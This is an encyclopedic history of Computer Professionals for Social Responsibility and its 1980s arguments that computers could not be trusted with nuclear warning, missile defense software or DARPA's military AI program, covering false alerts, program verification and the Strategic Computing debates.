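# Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility and its critique of military computing

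## How the group began and how it worked

Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (CPSR) was an American organization of computer scientists and engineers. It grew out of an electronic discussion at a research center in Palo Alto, California, in October 1981, and it dissolved in 2013. In the 1980s its members argued that governments should not rely on computers to make decisions in nuclear war, because nobody could establish beforehand that the hardware and software would work correctly when needed. They mainly criticized two American military programs of 1983, one for missile defense and one for artificial intelligence. From the mid-1980s the group also worked on privacy and civil liberties.

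Ronald Reagan had taken office in January 1981 promising to rearm, and relations between the United States and the Soviet Union were at their worst in years. Nuclear forces used computers at every stage of their operations. Computers sorted signals from early-warning radars and satellites, relayed messages between commanders, and guided missiles.

Many of the people who understood computers best were paid with military money. Finn and DuPont (2020), in *From closed world discourse to digital utopianism*, a history of CPSR's first decade, say the armed services were the main funders of American computer science and electrical engineering in this period. Around Palo Alto, Lockheed's missile and space business employed 24,000 people through the 1980s, nearly twice as many as the chip maker Intel. The Palo Alto Research Center (PARC) was an exception because it was funded by Xerox, the copier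 company. Computer scientists knew it as a place to do research without pressure to apply for grants from DARPA, the Defense Department's advanced research agency.

### From a mailing list to an organization

Severo Ornstein, who started the discussion, had come to PARC in 1976 partly because the work at his previous employer, the Massachusetts firm BBN, was becoming more and more military, as he explains in the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Severo Ornstein* (2015). His own career had begun in 1955, when he joined the MIT laboratory designing SAGE, a military air defense network in which computers took in radar data, tracked aircraft and helped Air Force crews direct interceptors.

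In *Computing in the Middle Ages*, Ornstein (2002) recalls that he knew nothing about air defense when the laboratory immediately assigned him to specify how neighboring SAGE centers should hand over the tracking of a plane that crossed from one area to the next. Programmers at another organization then wrote the code from his specification. He also describes a cup of coffee that disabled the prototype's card reader for two days, and a janitor whose broom hit an emergency switch and cut power to the whole center. These are funny stories from a memoir about a prototype, and they don't show how reliable SAGE was. Ornstein does think the system would have failed utterly if an enemy had jammed the radars, though none ever tried.

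After Reagan's election, Ornstein writes in his memoir, "I began to fear for my life." In October 1981, alarmed by the statements of Secretary of State Alexander Haig (whom the memoir wrongly calls Secretary of Defense), he sent a message over PARC's internal network describing his worries and announcing a discussion group. He later told the Computer History Museum that this took some nerve, because his colleagues never talked politics at work. Some replied that he shouldn't raise such things there, and others that the country had to be strong. Those who agreed with him began to meet, and researchers and graduate students from nearby Stanford University joined them. By the summer of 1982 the group was asking what computer professionals "could do to contribute to the movement for nuclear disarmament."

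SNAC's archival catalog entry, *Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility*, gives the clearest dates for the group's formation: an organizational meeting in June 1982 and incorporation in March 1983. Members chose the name at a meeting in Palo Alto later in the summer of 1982. Later accounts give different founding years, depending on which event their writers count. Schuler's (2013) notice of the group's end, *CPSR dissolution and Gary Chapman, Winner of CPSR's Norbert Wiener Award*, puts the launch in 1981. Stanford University Libraries' guide *Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, Records* (2025) gives 1982 as the year of creation but counts 32 years to the dissolution in 2013, which implies a start in 1981. The library's older guide, *Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility records* (2019), dates the start of organizing to 1981 and the incorporation to 1983.

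A general fear of nuclear war brought CPSR's members together. They had been arguing for more than a year about what their profession had to do with the threat before the government gave them specific programs to criticize. Reagan announced his missile defense program in the same month that CPSR incorporated, so the group cannot have formed to oppose it.

Ornstein and his wife, Laura Gould, ran the organization in its early years. Gould worked on computing in education and had been in the PARC group of Alan Kay, a pioneer of the personal computer. The couple had planned to live in Europe after Ornstein retired from PARC, but they stayed because they could find nobody else to keep CPSR going. Ornstein was its chairman for many years. Brian Cantwell Smith, a computer scientist at PARC with philosophical interests, was its first president. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist who had come to PARC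 in 1979, co-directed the Palo Alto group with John Larson and joined the national board in 1983. Terry Winograd, a Stanford professor known for an early program that could follow typed English instructions about toy blocks, took part from 1982 and was president by 1989.

### The physicians' model

The founders took as their model Physicians for Social Responsibility, an association of doctors dating from the 1960s. The doctors had shown how members of a profession could take a moral position on nuclear war while speaking as experts. In August 1982, several CPSR members discussed by email what had made the doctors effective and whether "purely" technical expertise could serve political ends.

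CPSR also copied the doctors' structure of local chapters, which Ornstein came to think was a mistake. Every town has doctors, but computer researchers were concentrated around Palo Alto, Boston and a few other places, and he could not think of a computer organization in Montana or Idaho whose staff might form a chapter. Chapters did form, first in cities where computer professionals knew the Palo Alto founders. Each chose its own projects, while Palo Alto set the national agenda in the early years. This loose structure caused problems from the beginning. In 1983 Peter Hubbard of the San Jose chapter wrote to the newsletter that the group was drifting away from the nuclear issue, and asked the editors to define its focus.

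Most of the work was reading and explaining. Volunteers went through military planning documents, compared what the planners wanted from computers with their own knowledge of the machines, and published the results in the newsletter, in scholarly journals and in the press. Eric Roberts, a later president, said CPSR did its "homework." The Boston chapter had a slide show for general audiences, *Reliability and Risk*, with a recorded soundtrack, about the dangers of using computers in war. It toured the country, and by 1987 CPSR was sending its speakers a training packet with a transcript, flyers and articles. The speakers faced a public very fond of computers. Steve Berlin of the Boston chapter liked to point out that *Time* had put the personal computer on the cover of its "Man of the Year" issue in January 1983, and he thought this enthusiasm had made it easier for the government to get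 money for missile defense.

CPSR's nonprofit status limited what it could do with its findings. When it registered, it published guidelines that required members to keep their work mainly educational and barred them from introducing or lobbying for specific legislation in CPSR's name. A chapter could therefore hold a public debate on whether a weapons system would work, but it could not campaign for a bill to cancel the system.

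Other professions were organizing in similar ways. Sperry (2018), in *Architects/Designers/Planners for Social Responsibility*, describes an architects' group founded in 1981 to oppose nuclear war and the militarism of the Reagan administration. It had chapters, a regular newsletter and a national board. In Boston, High Technology Professionals for Peace helped engineers find jobs outside defense contracting. A Silicon Valley group, the Technology and Society Committee, wanted to convert the local military economy to more useful production.

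Winograd had belonged to an earlier group of computer workers, Computer People for Peace, which activists in New York started in 1968 or 1969. According to The Outline's *Remembering the ’70s activist group that tried to save us*, it had about 200 members and had disbanded by 1974. Its causes were much broader than the early CPSR's. In 1971 it called on activists to protest at a big computer conference against corporate racism, unemployment caused by automation, and the use of information systems for social control. It also raised bail money for Sundiata Acoli, a jailed Black Panther. But in 1972 it used an argument that CPSR later adopted, telling Congress that its members could not let the public believe they were technically able to build government data banks with the protections people needed.

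According to Finn and DuPont, CPSR differed from other anti-nuclear groups of the 1980s because it questioned whether the technology was reliable, while the others questioned the ethics of the arms race. Unlike an architect who opposed nuclear weapons and spoke as a respected citizen, a programmer could say something about whether the machinery would work. In May 1984 the trade magazine *Computing* called CPSR "the most interesting and fastest growing of all such organizations."

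### What membership cost

CPSR members took some risk in criticizing the main source of money in their field. In the first issue of the newsletter, in the summer of 1983, Gould reported that the National Computer Conference, a major event for the profession, had refused CPSR space for a booth. Finn and DuPont write that military funding was so pervasive that some people lost professional opportunities because of their membership, although they name no particular cases. Members of the Technology and Society Committee who worked on defense contracts risked losing their security clearances.

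PARC's management neither supported the activism nor threatened anyone over it, according to early members interviewed decades later. People who had lost their jobs over CPSR might have told it differently. The members' account is plausible, though, because Xerox did not depend on DARPA for PARC's budget and researchers of this rank were hard to replace. Finn and DuPont add that CPSR presented its activism as an individual moral choice and, unlike a union, made no demands on employers, which helped to spare its members direct retaliation. Silicon Valley chip companies, by contrast, fired people who tried to organize unions in their factories, where many of the workers were immigrant women exposed to toxic chemicals.

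### Wrong, or unworkable?

From the start, the members disagreed about what they should say in public. Suchman often led these conversations, and in the summer of 1982 she put the choice to the others. They could object to the militarization of computing on political and moral grounds, arguing that building such systems was wrong, or only on technical grounds, arguing that the systems would not work. A technical objection, unlike a moral one, no longer holds once somebody makes the systems work. Until then, it invites the reply that the government should pay for more research.

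Smith strongly favored technical arguments, especially those that showed the public what computers cannot do. This approach had several advantages. Computer scientists have no special authority on whether nuclear deterrence is moral, but they do know how large programs are built and how they fail. A technical case also let people of different politics work together. CPSR prescribed no ideology, and members whom Finn and DuPont interviewed remembered little partisan talk. Technical arguments also suited an organization that could educate but not lobby.

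Suchman and Larson explained in the first newsletter that local meetings were for learning the history and politics of the arms race and discussing "the underlying morality of technologies designed for global warfare." In public, members would comment specifically on the role of computers in nuclear weapons and strategy.

The group's public texts never quite kept to this. The general statement that Smith circulated in 1982, after much debate at meetings and some drafts that were more alarmist, described the growing role of computers in the threat of nuclear war. It also deplored the use of members' skills for weapons that "contribute less to our security than to our common peril," a judgment about defense policy that knowledge of programming cannot settle. An advertisement written for the *San Jose Mercury News* stayed closer to the members' expertise, warning that computer failure and human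 error, "singly or in combination, could accidentally trigger a nuclear war."

Even the advertisement's argument needs a moral premise. Payroll programs also contain errors, but companies use them and correct the mistakes as they come up. Going from "this system will contain errors" to "nobody should build it" requires adding that an error here could kill millions of people and leave no chance of a correction, and that no one is entitled to take such a risk. CPSR could leave most of this unsaid because hardly anyone disputes it. An opponent could still argue that the computer should be compared with the alternative. If that alternative is a frightened officer with ten minutes to decide, the computer's faults do not by themselves show that the country is safer without it.

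Finn and DuPont see a different weakness. They argue that by speaking as the professionals who know best, CPSR started on a path toward technocracy, in which influence belongs to whoever has the expertise. Some in the field objected to the group's gloom about computers. John McCarthy, the Stanford researcher who gave artificial intelligence its name, had among his computer files a short text from August 1984 titled *Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility*. Its opening lines, which do not mention war, state that computers offer many opportunities to improve society and that part of the responsibility of computer professionals is to recognize these and help realize them.

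## Could computers be trusted with nuclear warning and missile defense?

On October 5, 1960, the American early-warning station at Thule, Greenland, reported a large force of Soviet missiles heading for the United States. Its radar had picked up echoes from the rising moon, which nobody had considered when deciding how the system should treat such signals. CPSR members often retold this incident, and their accounts differ. Smith (1985), in *The Limits of Correctness*, writes that the officers who discussed the warning dismissed it because tensions were fairly low, the equipment was new and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York. Borning (1987), in *Computer System Reliability and Nuclear War*, adds that the system gave the attack a certainty of 99.9 percent. Thompson, in *There Will Always Be Another Moonrise*, written with a British group called Computing and Social Responsibility,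 says that a Canadian air marshal needed 15 to 20 minutes to establish that the warning was false. These details are less certain than the cause of the false alarm, since Smith's notes trace the story to newspaper and wire reports from December 1960, two months later.

Two later alerts had more ordinary causes. On November 9, 1979, staff at NORAD, the North American air defense command in Colorado, ran a test tape that simulated a Soviet attack. Through human error, the computer they used was connected to the live warning system. Ten fighters took off during the six-minute alert. Schaefer (1981), in *'Launch On Warning'*, adds that missile bases went on a low-level alert, in which crews take the launch keys out of their strongboxes and put them in the slots.

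At 1:26 a.m. on June 3, 1980, the displays at the Strategic Air Command near Omaha showed two submarine-launched missiles approaching, and 18 seconds later more appeared. NORAD had no sign of an attack. The screens cleared, then showed land-based missiles. The duty controller ordered about 100 B-52 bomber crews to start their engines, and a command plane took off in Hawaii. But the command posts were receiving different numbers, with no logical pattern, and the officers canceled the alert after 3 minutes and 12 seconds. A chip had failed in a computer that relayed NORAD's warnings. This computer constantly sent filler messages to test the line, in the same form as attack messages but with a zero for the number of missiles. The broken chip replaced the zero with random digits, and the messages carried none of the standard checks for transmission errors.

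Better engineering could have prevented the 1980 alert. Schaefer reports that Senators Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater, who investigated it, found that NORAD was adding error checks and a separate test site, but they still expected more false alerts. The false alert caused by the moon was a harder problem, because nothing had broken.

### What a proof can establish

By the 1980s computer scientists could prove mathematically that some small programs were correct, and the Defense Department had spent millions of dollars on this technique, called program verification. Smith, CPSR's first president, wrote his paper for a congress of physicians against nuclear war in Budapest in the summer of 1985. He asked whether people could feel safer if somebody proved the programs for automatic missile launching correct. He answered no, and his argument depends on distinguishing four things.

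The *program* is the list of steps that the computer carries out, and the *specification* states what those steps should achieve. For a milk delivery, the specification might ask for one stop at each store over the shortest total distance, while the program would have to list every turn. Both rest on a *model*, a simplified picture of whatever matters to the task. The computer acts in the *world*, which always contains things that the model leaves out. Some traffic lights, for example, were designed with cars in mind and detect waiting vehicles by their metal. A cyclist may wait in vain because a bicycle contains too little iron.

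A proof of correctness shows that the program meets the specification. Smith explains how little this can mean with a program for factoring numbers, whose specification reads:

Given a number C, produce numbers A and B such that A × B = C.

A programmer writes a program that tries pairs of numbers, A and B, and stops only when A × B = C. This proves that any answer it gives meets the specification. Then somebody enters 14, expecting 2 and 7, and gets 1 and 14. The proof was sound, but the programmer forgot to specify that 1 and the number itself don't count. Adding the conditions A ≠ 1 and B ≠ 1 still allows −1 and −14. Requiring whole numbers greater than 1 gives 2 and 7, but then 13 has no answer, and somebody has to decide what the program should do with prime numbers.

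Suppose the builders of the 1960 warning system had written a formal specification that required the program to report an attack whenever the radar echoes had a certain pattern. They would have taken the pattern from a model of the sky that included missiles but not the moon. A program that reported an attack at moonrise would have met this specification, and a proof would have confirmed it. Smith therefore wanted his colleagues to speak of "relative consistency" between two descriptions instead of "correctness". He still thought proofs were worth attempting, because the work forces programmers to spell out their assumptions and they often find mistakes while doing it.

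Simulation has the same problem, because the people who write a simulator use the same model to decide which objects will appear on the simulated radar. If they have not thought of the moon, it will not appear in the simulation. Smith argues that only use in the real setting can test the model against the world.

Routine use exposes some of these mistakes quickly. Borning points out that a warning system will soon encounter the rising moon, for example. Mistakes that appear only in a crisis, when forces are on alert and unusual signals are coming in, are more worrying because nobody can stage real crises to find them.

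This argument rules out a guarantee, but it doesn't establish how likely a failure is. Smith accepts that people cannot offer a guarantee either. He writes that human reasoning also works with partial models, and that a person who had to decide within seconds whether to annihilate Europe should make us uneasy for much the same reasons as a computer. He suggests that treaty negotiators look for ways to slow the weapons down. That is a fair answer to anyone who thinks a computer would do no worse than a frightened officer, because more time would help the officer and make the automatic decision unnecessary.

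Ladkin (1996), in *Limiting Program Verification*, objects that Smith claims too much. Finding the greatest common divisor of two small whole numbers is a purely mathematical task, so a program's specification can state it exactly, without a simplified model of the world. Leaving out details need not distort a description, either. Ladkin's statement that his jacket is red is true or false whether or not he mentions its size. He also borrows an argument from the philosopher George Berkeley. If we knew the world only through models, we could never tell whether a model resembled it. Since we sometimes can tell, we must have some direct knowledge of the world, which we could put straight into the specification.

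This is a good reply to Smith's general thesis, but it does little to answer him on nuclear warning. Ladkin himself lists missile early warning among the systems for which it may be impossible to establish precisely that the system does what its users intend. Smith wrote in 1985 that verification worked only for programs of up to several hundred lines. Ladkin knew of no good reason why future methods should fail on very large programs, and he cites proofs from 1992 about machine code for a commercial microprocessor. Such progress removes an obstacle that Smith mentioned only in passing, but even a proof for a program of ten million lines would not show whether its specification had allowed for events such as the moon rising.

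### Launch on warning

The hurry that worried Smith came partly from a policy called launch on warning, under which a country fires its missiles when sensors report an attack, before any enemy warhead has exploded. Borning, a computer scientist at the University of Washington who worked with CPSR, explains that the policy attracted planners because missiles had become accurate enough to threaten other missiles in their silos. A country that waited might lose its land-based missiles, so planners considered launching them before the attacker's warheads arrived. Submarines at sea would survive either way, but American doctrine required the land-based missiles to be able to retaliate too.

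An intercontinental missile took about 30 minutes to fly from the Soviet Union to the United States. Satellites could detect the launch almost immediately, but the radars in Alaska, Greenland and Britain could detect the missile only about halfway through its flight. This left about 15 minutes to confirm the report, reach the president, make a decision and get orders to the crews. The Soviet Union would have had 12 minutes or less if NATO fired its Pershing II missiles from Western Europe.

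Each side could also alarm the other. If American bombers start their engines because of a broken chip, the Soviets may notice and raise the readiness of their own forces, which American sensors will then detect. Borning therefore treats the two arsenals as a single system whose parts become more tightly coupled as tension rises. Pentagon officials saw no Soviet reaction in June 1980, but when reporters asked, they could not promise that there would be none to another false alert.

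His best illustration is a false alarm that involved no computer error. On the night of November 5, 1956, during the Suez crisis and the Hungarian uprising, American commanders heard of unidentified jets over Turkey, 100 Soviet fighters over Syria, a British bomber shot down there, and a Soviet fleet moving through the Dardanelles. General Andrew Goodpaster reportedly feared that this would set off NATO's war plan, which called for a single massive nuclear attack. The jets were a flock of swans, the fighters were escorting Syria's president, the bomber had broken down, and the fleet was on a scheduled exercise. People can evidently put together a false pattern without a machine's help, and in this case having time to find out more saved the situation.

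Richard Garwin, a physicist and defense consultant, nevertheless wanted the United States to have a reliable system for launching under attack, ready in case its submarines became vulnerable. When redundant infrared satellites reported a massive attack, national leaders would judge only whether the attack was real, and about 50 Minuteman missiles would launch unarmed. A coded command could arm them in flight. Garwin calculated that even if 1,000 random signals reached the missiles every minute, the risk of one matching the firing code would shorten the average human life by less than a tenth of a second.

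Borning accepts the arithmetic, but it covers only accidental codes. Garwin's plan dropped the existing requirement that radar, a different kind of sensor, confirm satellite reports. Soviet commanders who saw 50 missiles coming might well fire back, since they could not know the warheads were unarmed. According to Schaefer, Garwin thought the risk of a mistaken launch was worth taking because the plan would deter a Soviet first strike, and because missiles that were not aimed at Soviet silos could not be used for an American first strike. Borning and Garwin therefore disagreed largely about whether a surprise attack was a greater danger than a mistaken launch, which depended as much on Soviet intentions as on computers.

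Like most reviewers, Borning thought that the United States had been "nowhere near to launching its missiles" during the false alerts of 1979 and 1980, because officers had time to notice that something was wrong and the rules required confirmation by radar. He concluded that an isolated computer error was probably not a primary risk, and that the main danger was a computer or human error during an international crisis, with both sides already on alert. This conclusion strengthens his case against launch on warning, which would use up the minutes that had made the alerts harmless. Bruce Blair, a former launch control officer, told Congress that American forces were in fact "operationally geared for launch on warning."

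Clifford Johnson, a computer professional from London, tried to have the policy of launch on warning declared unconstitutional. He filed a complaint on February 29, 1984, with CPSR's advice and endorsement, and Neumann (1985) published its main count in *Forum on Risks to the Public in Computer Systems*, an electronic digest. Johnson argued that launch on warning left the president no time to make a competent judgment, so a computer error could start a war even though the Constitution gives Congress the power to declare one. The district court dismissed the case on July 18, 1984. Johnson appealed, and a lawyer argued for him before three Ninth Circuit judges in July 1985, according to the transcript of *Johnson vs. Weinberger* (1985). In February 1987, Borning still listed a case, *Johnson v. Secretary of Defense*, as pending in the district court in San Francisco.

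### The software for "Star Wars"

Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative, nicknamed "Star Wars," raised the same problem on a larger scale. In March 1983 the president asked scientists for a way to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete." The system would attack Soviet missiles in several stages, starting within about 90 seconds of launch, leaving almost no time for a human to decide. Sensors and weapons would have to find the missiles, track them, tell warheads from decoys, assign targets and check which ones they had destroyed. A study team working for the Defense Department estimated that this would take 6 to 10 million lines of code.

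David Parnas, a software engineering specialist, sat on the panel that was to advise the program on computing. He had worked on software for military aircraft for more than eight years and had no objection to defense research. On June 28, 1985, he resigned and handed in eight short essays, which he published as *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (Parnas, 1985). The essays start from a difference between software and older kinds of engineering. In a system described by continuous mathematics, a small change in the input causes a small change in the output, so engineers can rule out surprises by analysis and some testing. In software, a tiny change can send the program down a different path, and there are far too many paths to test.

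Programmers cope with this by trial and error. They release a program when the rate of new errors has fallen far enough, and they go on repairing it in use. Parnas mentions programmers whom the Navy flew to its ships by helicopter, and debugging notes on the walls of trucks that carried computers in Vietnam. Missile defense ruled out this way of working:

- **Unknown targets.** The software must contain assumptions about enemy missiles and decoys, but the enemy can change them on the day of battle. It can also destroy part of the system, so nobody knows beforehand which computers, sensors and communication links will be working.
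- **No realistic test.** Even minor changes to the software of a military aircraft require flight tests that come close to battle conditions, and errors still turn up in combat. Nobody can rehearse a nuclear attack in this way.
- **No time for repair.** The battle would be over before programmers could find an error and correct it.

Parnas did not expect verification to help. The proofs he had seen dealt with programs of well under 500 lines, and nobody had a trustworthy specification for missile defense that a program could be proved to meet. He also did not expect help from artificial intelligence, which DARPA was promoting for other weapons. He wrote that he could not build the system even with all the resources he wanted, and he doubted that 20 years of research would change this.

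John McCarthy, whose optimism about computers had already set him apart from CPSR, thought the critics were claiming too much authority. In July 1985 he drafted a reply to Parnas and CPSR, *Computing for SDI* (1985), and in August he wrote on a Stanford bulletin board that no accepted principle of computer science ruled out writing and debugging any particular program that was mathematically possible. Parnas answered that he had never said otherwise. He claimed that nobody could *know* the program worked, because nobody could be confident that it met its specification or that the specification was right. This claim is weaker than "it can't be done" and much harder to refute. It is also enough for his purpose, since a president could hardly give up nuclear deterrence for a shield that might not work.

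Neumann's digest also carried a more practical objection. Martin Moore had written most of the central software for the system that destroys stray rockets at Cape Canaveral. Nobody could test it fully without blowing up a rocket, and a failure could kill thousands of people, yet Moore judged the risk acceptably low. He has a point that engineers rely on things they cannot test completely. But his system deals with rockets whose builders know how they fly, while a missile defense system would also have to handle an enemy's attempts to deceive it.

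The same issue includes a report by Jim Horning, a computer scientist who spent a day with the panel after Parnas had left it. He found its members serious and open to criticism. They agreed with Parnas that existing methods could not produce the software as planners had first described it, and they were looking for ways to change the problem. Horning had assumed that missile defense needed more reliable software than business does, but the panel thought it could lower the reliability requirement to make the job easier. He heard one suggestion that the system need not work, as long as it was a credible deterrent.

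### The debate at MIT and what followed

In 1985, CPSR's Boston chapter held a debate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on whether the computing requirements of missile defense could be met. *"Star Wars" Revisited* (Bowyer, 2002) describes the event, which Michael Dertouzos moderated. Parnas and Joseph Weizenbaum, who both later received CPSR's Norbert Wiener Award, argued that the software was not feasible. Charles Seitz and Danny Cohen, who chaired the advisory panel, argued that it was. According to Bowyer's *Video Review*, Weizenbaum, who wrote *Computer Power and Human Reason*, argued that nobody can write software for a system whose specifications cannot be known in advance.

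Seitz replied that everything depended on the architecture. He argued that a hierarchy of fairly independent parts would be natural to design, and that engineers could build and test each part separately. Cohen pointed to the space shuttle, which also needed large, complex software. Parnas answered that NASA can postpone a launch up to the last second, but the president cannot telephone Moscow to postpone a nuclear war. Bowyer, who later taught the debate to students, gives a simplified summary in which Parnas says "We can't test it" and Seitz replies "We can build it." He thinks that Parnas's technical argument is essentially right and that Seitz did not refute it.

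The panel's report, published under the name Eastport Study Group, made Seitz's case at greater length. It treated software as the most important problem and recommended a decentralized defense, in which battle stations would need little coordination. This would help with one real weakness, since a station could keep fighting after losing contact with the others. Borning, drawing on Parnas, answers that a station acting alone would have to do everything the whole system was supposed to do, with all the complexity that involves. The stations would also affect one another even if they exchanged no messages, because debris and noise from a warhead destroyed by one could confuse the sensors of the next. Only a realistic battle would show how well the designers had understood these effects.

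A defense could also activate when there was no attack. This would be less dangerous than launching a nuclear missile by mistake, but Borning feared that the other side might take it for the start of an attack, or that it would trigger further alerts. General James Abrahamson, who ran the program, suggested putting important parts under automatic control only during a crisis. That would reduce accidents in quiet times, but the automatic controls would still be on during a crisis, when an accident would do the most harm.

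The defense that Reagan described "was never built," according to Jacky's *Against artificial intelligence in weapons*, so its software was never used in battle and Parnas's prediction remains untested. Later supporters of missile defense made a case that did not depend on trustworthy software. Bowyer notes that in 2001 Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld was prepared to deploy some systems before testing was complete, and argued that even a defense that did not work properly would make an adversary think twice. Such a defense would still fall short of Reagan's promise to make nuclear weapons obsolete, because the adversary would still have them.

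## The case against artificial intelligence in weapons

CPSR's other main target was the Strategic Computing Initiative, DARPA's program to build artificial intelligence (AI) and faster computers for military use. *Strategic Computing*, the DARPA plan of October 28, 1983, that launched the program, estimated that the first five years would cost about $600 million.

DARPA wanted computers that could cope with surprises on the spot. The need was explained with a story about an automatic tracking radar that had failed in a recent war. The other side, which had the same radar, sent planes over the horizon in groups of four, which then suddenly split up in four directions. The radar pointed at the center of the group, jittered, and lost all four. The solution was simple, but nobody at the front could program it. Engineers at home had to recreate the situation, write new software and fly it out,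 which took several days.

DARPA's main hope was the expert system, a program that applies rules taken from human specialists. To build one that could navigate a city, programmers would work out exactly how a person uses a map and landmarks, and turn that into rules. The agency's officials believed that the methods for capturing practical knowledge, expert knowledge and even "common sense" as rules "have solidified."

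DARPA chose three applications to drive the research. For the Army, it wanted an unmanned vehicle that could choose its own route, drive 50 kilometers across country at up to 60 kilometers an hour, and report what it saw. The vehicle's navigation program would need about 6,500 rules and would have to perform 7,000 rule applications a second, at least 70 times as fast as existing systems. For the Air Force, a "pilot's associate" would take over routine chores in the cockpit and spot faults early. For the Navy, a "battle management system" would suggest what an enemy fleet intended, propose responses, predict their results, and write out the plan the commander chose.

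None of these three machines was meant to decide on its own to kill anyone. But the officials also imagined "completely autonomous" vehicles for attack missions, and expected defense against nuclear missiles to require "almost complete reliance" on automated systems.

Congress gave DARPA the money largely because it feared Japan, which had announced its own AI program, the Fifth Generation. In *Strategic Computing*, a history that DARPA commissioned and later stopped funding, Roland and Shiman (2002) report that DARPA's leaders thought Japan was far behind but used the threat in Congress anyway. The program's budget rose from $50 million in its first year to $95 million in its second. The reporter Lloyd Schwartz wrote at the time that Pentagon officials had told Congress that "men and computers will operate as collaborators" in controlling complex weapons.

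### The 1985 assessment

Ornstein, Smith and Suchman published CPSR's answer in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 1984 and in *Communications of the ACM*, a leading computing journal, in February 1985. The magazine *Computers and People* reprinted it that spring. The three objected to relying on automated decisions in critical military situations. They accepted that AI was an important technology and did not oppose DARPA's research on chips and software, or military projects as such.

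The critique begins with the speed of modern war. Weapons had become faster and more powerful, and commanders controlled them through large, indirect systems, so a miscalculation could spread before anyone could stop it. DARPA's officials saw this danger too. By the critics' account, the officials reasoned that faster battles force commanders to use computers, but existing computers fail when something unexpected happens. Commanders then have to fall back on people, who cannot keep up without computers, so the officials concluded that the military needed much better computers.

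Ornstein, Smith and Suchman replied that this gave no grounds for trusting the new computers. Any computer system, with or without AI, responds sensibly only to a limited range of situations. False alerts of missile attack had shown this, and each time so far, people with common sense had time to step in. A machine that replaced those people would need common sense too.

The authors illustrated common sense with the example of giving a friend directions to your house. You don't explain what to do about fallen trees, accidents or flat tires, because you assume the friend will manage. Any part of a person's experience may matter, and nobody can tell beforehand which part will. They concluded that this undermined every attempt to write common sense down as rules, and wrote that expert systems had less of it than a small child. An unforeseen event could therefore make such a system behave bizarrely,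 and DARPA had described war as increasingly unpredictable.

The authors thought DARPA was hoping for reliable decisions in circumstances where there might be no way to get them, "with computers or with humans," so they did not conclude that officers should make the decisions instead. Earlier attempts to gain an advantage through new weapons had created the time pressure, and the authors expected "intelligent" weapons to be another futile attempt to solve a political problem with technology.

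The argument about rules would no longer apply to a machine with common sense, but such a machine might still have too little time and information to tell an attack from an accident.

The article is less fair to DARPA when it states that DARPA clearly meant automatic systems to control strategic weapons. The passage it quotes comes from a discussion of commanders' worries about automation and concerns missile defense, which was not one of the three applications. DARPA did note, however, that the technology for the naval system could also support missile defense.

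To show how far confidence in computers could go, CPSR's critique quoted a newspaper report of a Senate hearing in April 1984. Robert Cooper, DARPA's director, and other officials acknowledged that a space laser might have to fire at Soviet missiles so quickly that a computer rather than the White House would make the decision. Senator Paul Tsongas suggested running R2-D2, the robot from the *Star Wars* films, for president, because "at least he'd be on line all the time." When Senator Joseph Biden asked the officials to assume that the president made a mistake, Cooper interrupted, "We might have the technology so he couldn't make a mistake." Biden replied that Cooper had convinced him he didn't want Cooper running the program.

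Roland and Shiman add that Cooper opposed the missile defense program and was defending it out of loyalty. His remark is therefore poor evidence of what he expected from Strategic Computing, but it does show what a senior official was willing to tell senators about computers and nuclear war.

### The defense of the program

Most computer scientists welcomed Strategic Computing. Mark Stefik, who worked on expert systems at PARC, reviewed it in *Strategic computing at DARPA*, published in *Communications of the ACM* in July 1985. He found it ambitious, perhaps overscheduled, and unclear in some of its definitions, "but basically sound." His judgment of the plan to build faster and more intelligent computers is compatible with much of what the CPSR authors had written, since they accepted the research and objected to its possible military uses.

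The Pentagon's own advisers endorsed the applications too. In the Defense Science Board's *Military Applications of New-Generation Computing Technologies* (1984), a panel under the geneticist Joshua Lederberg called DARPA "absolutely right" to organize the research around three specific military problems. But the panel also noted that a demonstration might use 100 rules and take a day to respond, while a system for life-or-death situations might need 10,000 rules and have to respond within a second. Collecting these rules could cost more than all the hardware and software, because it required understanding the human behavior that the program was supposed to imitate. This resembles CPSR's objection about common sense, although the panel treated the problem as an expense, while CPSR thought it could not be solved.

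Two members had stronger doubts. Robert Everett, who had helped develop the SAGE air defense system, thought the military needed a better understanding of its problems more than it needed extra computer power. Frederick Brooks, who had led the software work for IBM's System/360 computer, feared "wasting a generation of our brightest young scientists" on problems that were not ready to be solved. Neither tried to stop the program. According to Roland and Shiman, CPSR's opposition even helped the program by making it more credible in the Pentagon. Officers who read the plan also imagined walking war machines and liked the idea.

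Many researchers cared more about the money than the machines. One participant at a 1985 conference said, "Strategic Computing is already a success. We've got the money." Military money had produced good science before. According to *DARPA's Impact on AI* (2020), the agency's early support launched a "golden age" of AI research. In the 1960s, a DARPA project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology spent about a third of its $2.3 million annual budget on AI, with few specific objectives.

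The Strategic Computing program set timetables and demonstrations, and DARPA expected its three applications to "pull" the research. In a 1987 paper, *Strategic Computing Research and the Universities*, Terry Winograd of CPSR examined how this affected academic computer scientists. He warned that military funding carried conditions that could be subtle and confusing. A computer vision researcher might never work on a weapon, but the next demonstration of the program's autonomous vehicle could still influence which problems got funded. Few university departments could avoid this pressure as PARC did.

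The critics collected their arguments in *Computers in Battle: Will They Work?* (1987), edited by David Bellin and Gary Chapman, CPSR's executive director. Chapman wrote about the new generation of high-technology weapons, Tom Athanasiou about AI as a military technology, Borning about nuclear warning, and Parnas about how far computers in weapons can be trusted. Clark Thomborson covered military funding of academic computer science, and the philosopher John Ladd covered ends and means in computerized war.

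Jon Jacky of the University of Washington wrote the chapter on Strategic Computing. It describes how DARPA, once a "benevolent sponsor of generic research," in Jacky's words, became "militant and politicized," and how computer scientists made excuses for it. In *Re: Computer enhancements of warfare*, a message to an online forum on military technology, Jacky (1989) later recommended the book as "quite partisan" but extremely well researched, and acknowledged that he had written part of it.

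### What the money bought

The Army's vehicle had the most trouble. The aerospace company Martin Marietta built it under a $10.6 million contract, and in its first demonstration, in 1985, it followed a road for about 1,000 meters in about 1,000 seconds. The Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management*, a generally favorable account of the three applications, reports that between demonstrations, small changes in light, shadows or road conditions made the vehicle behave differently from day to day. One program for avoiding obstacles worked on the demonstration road but not in a parking lot.

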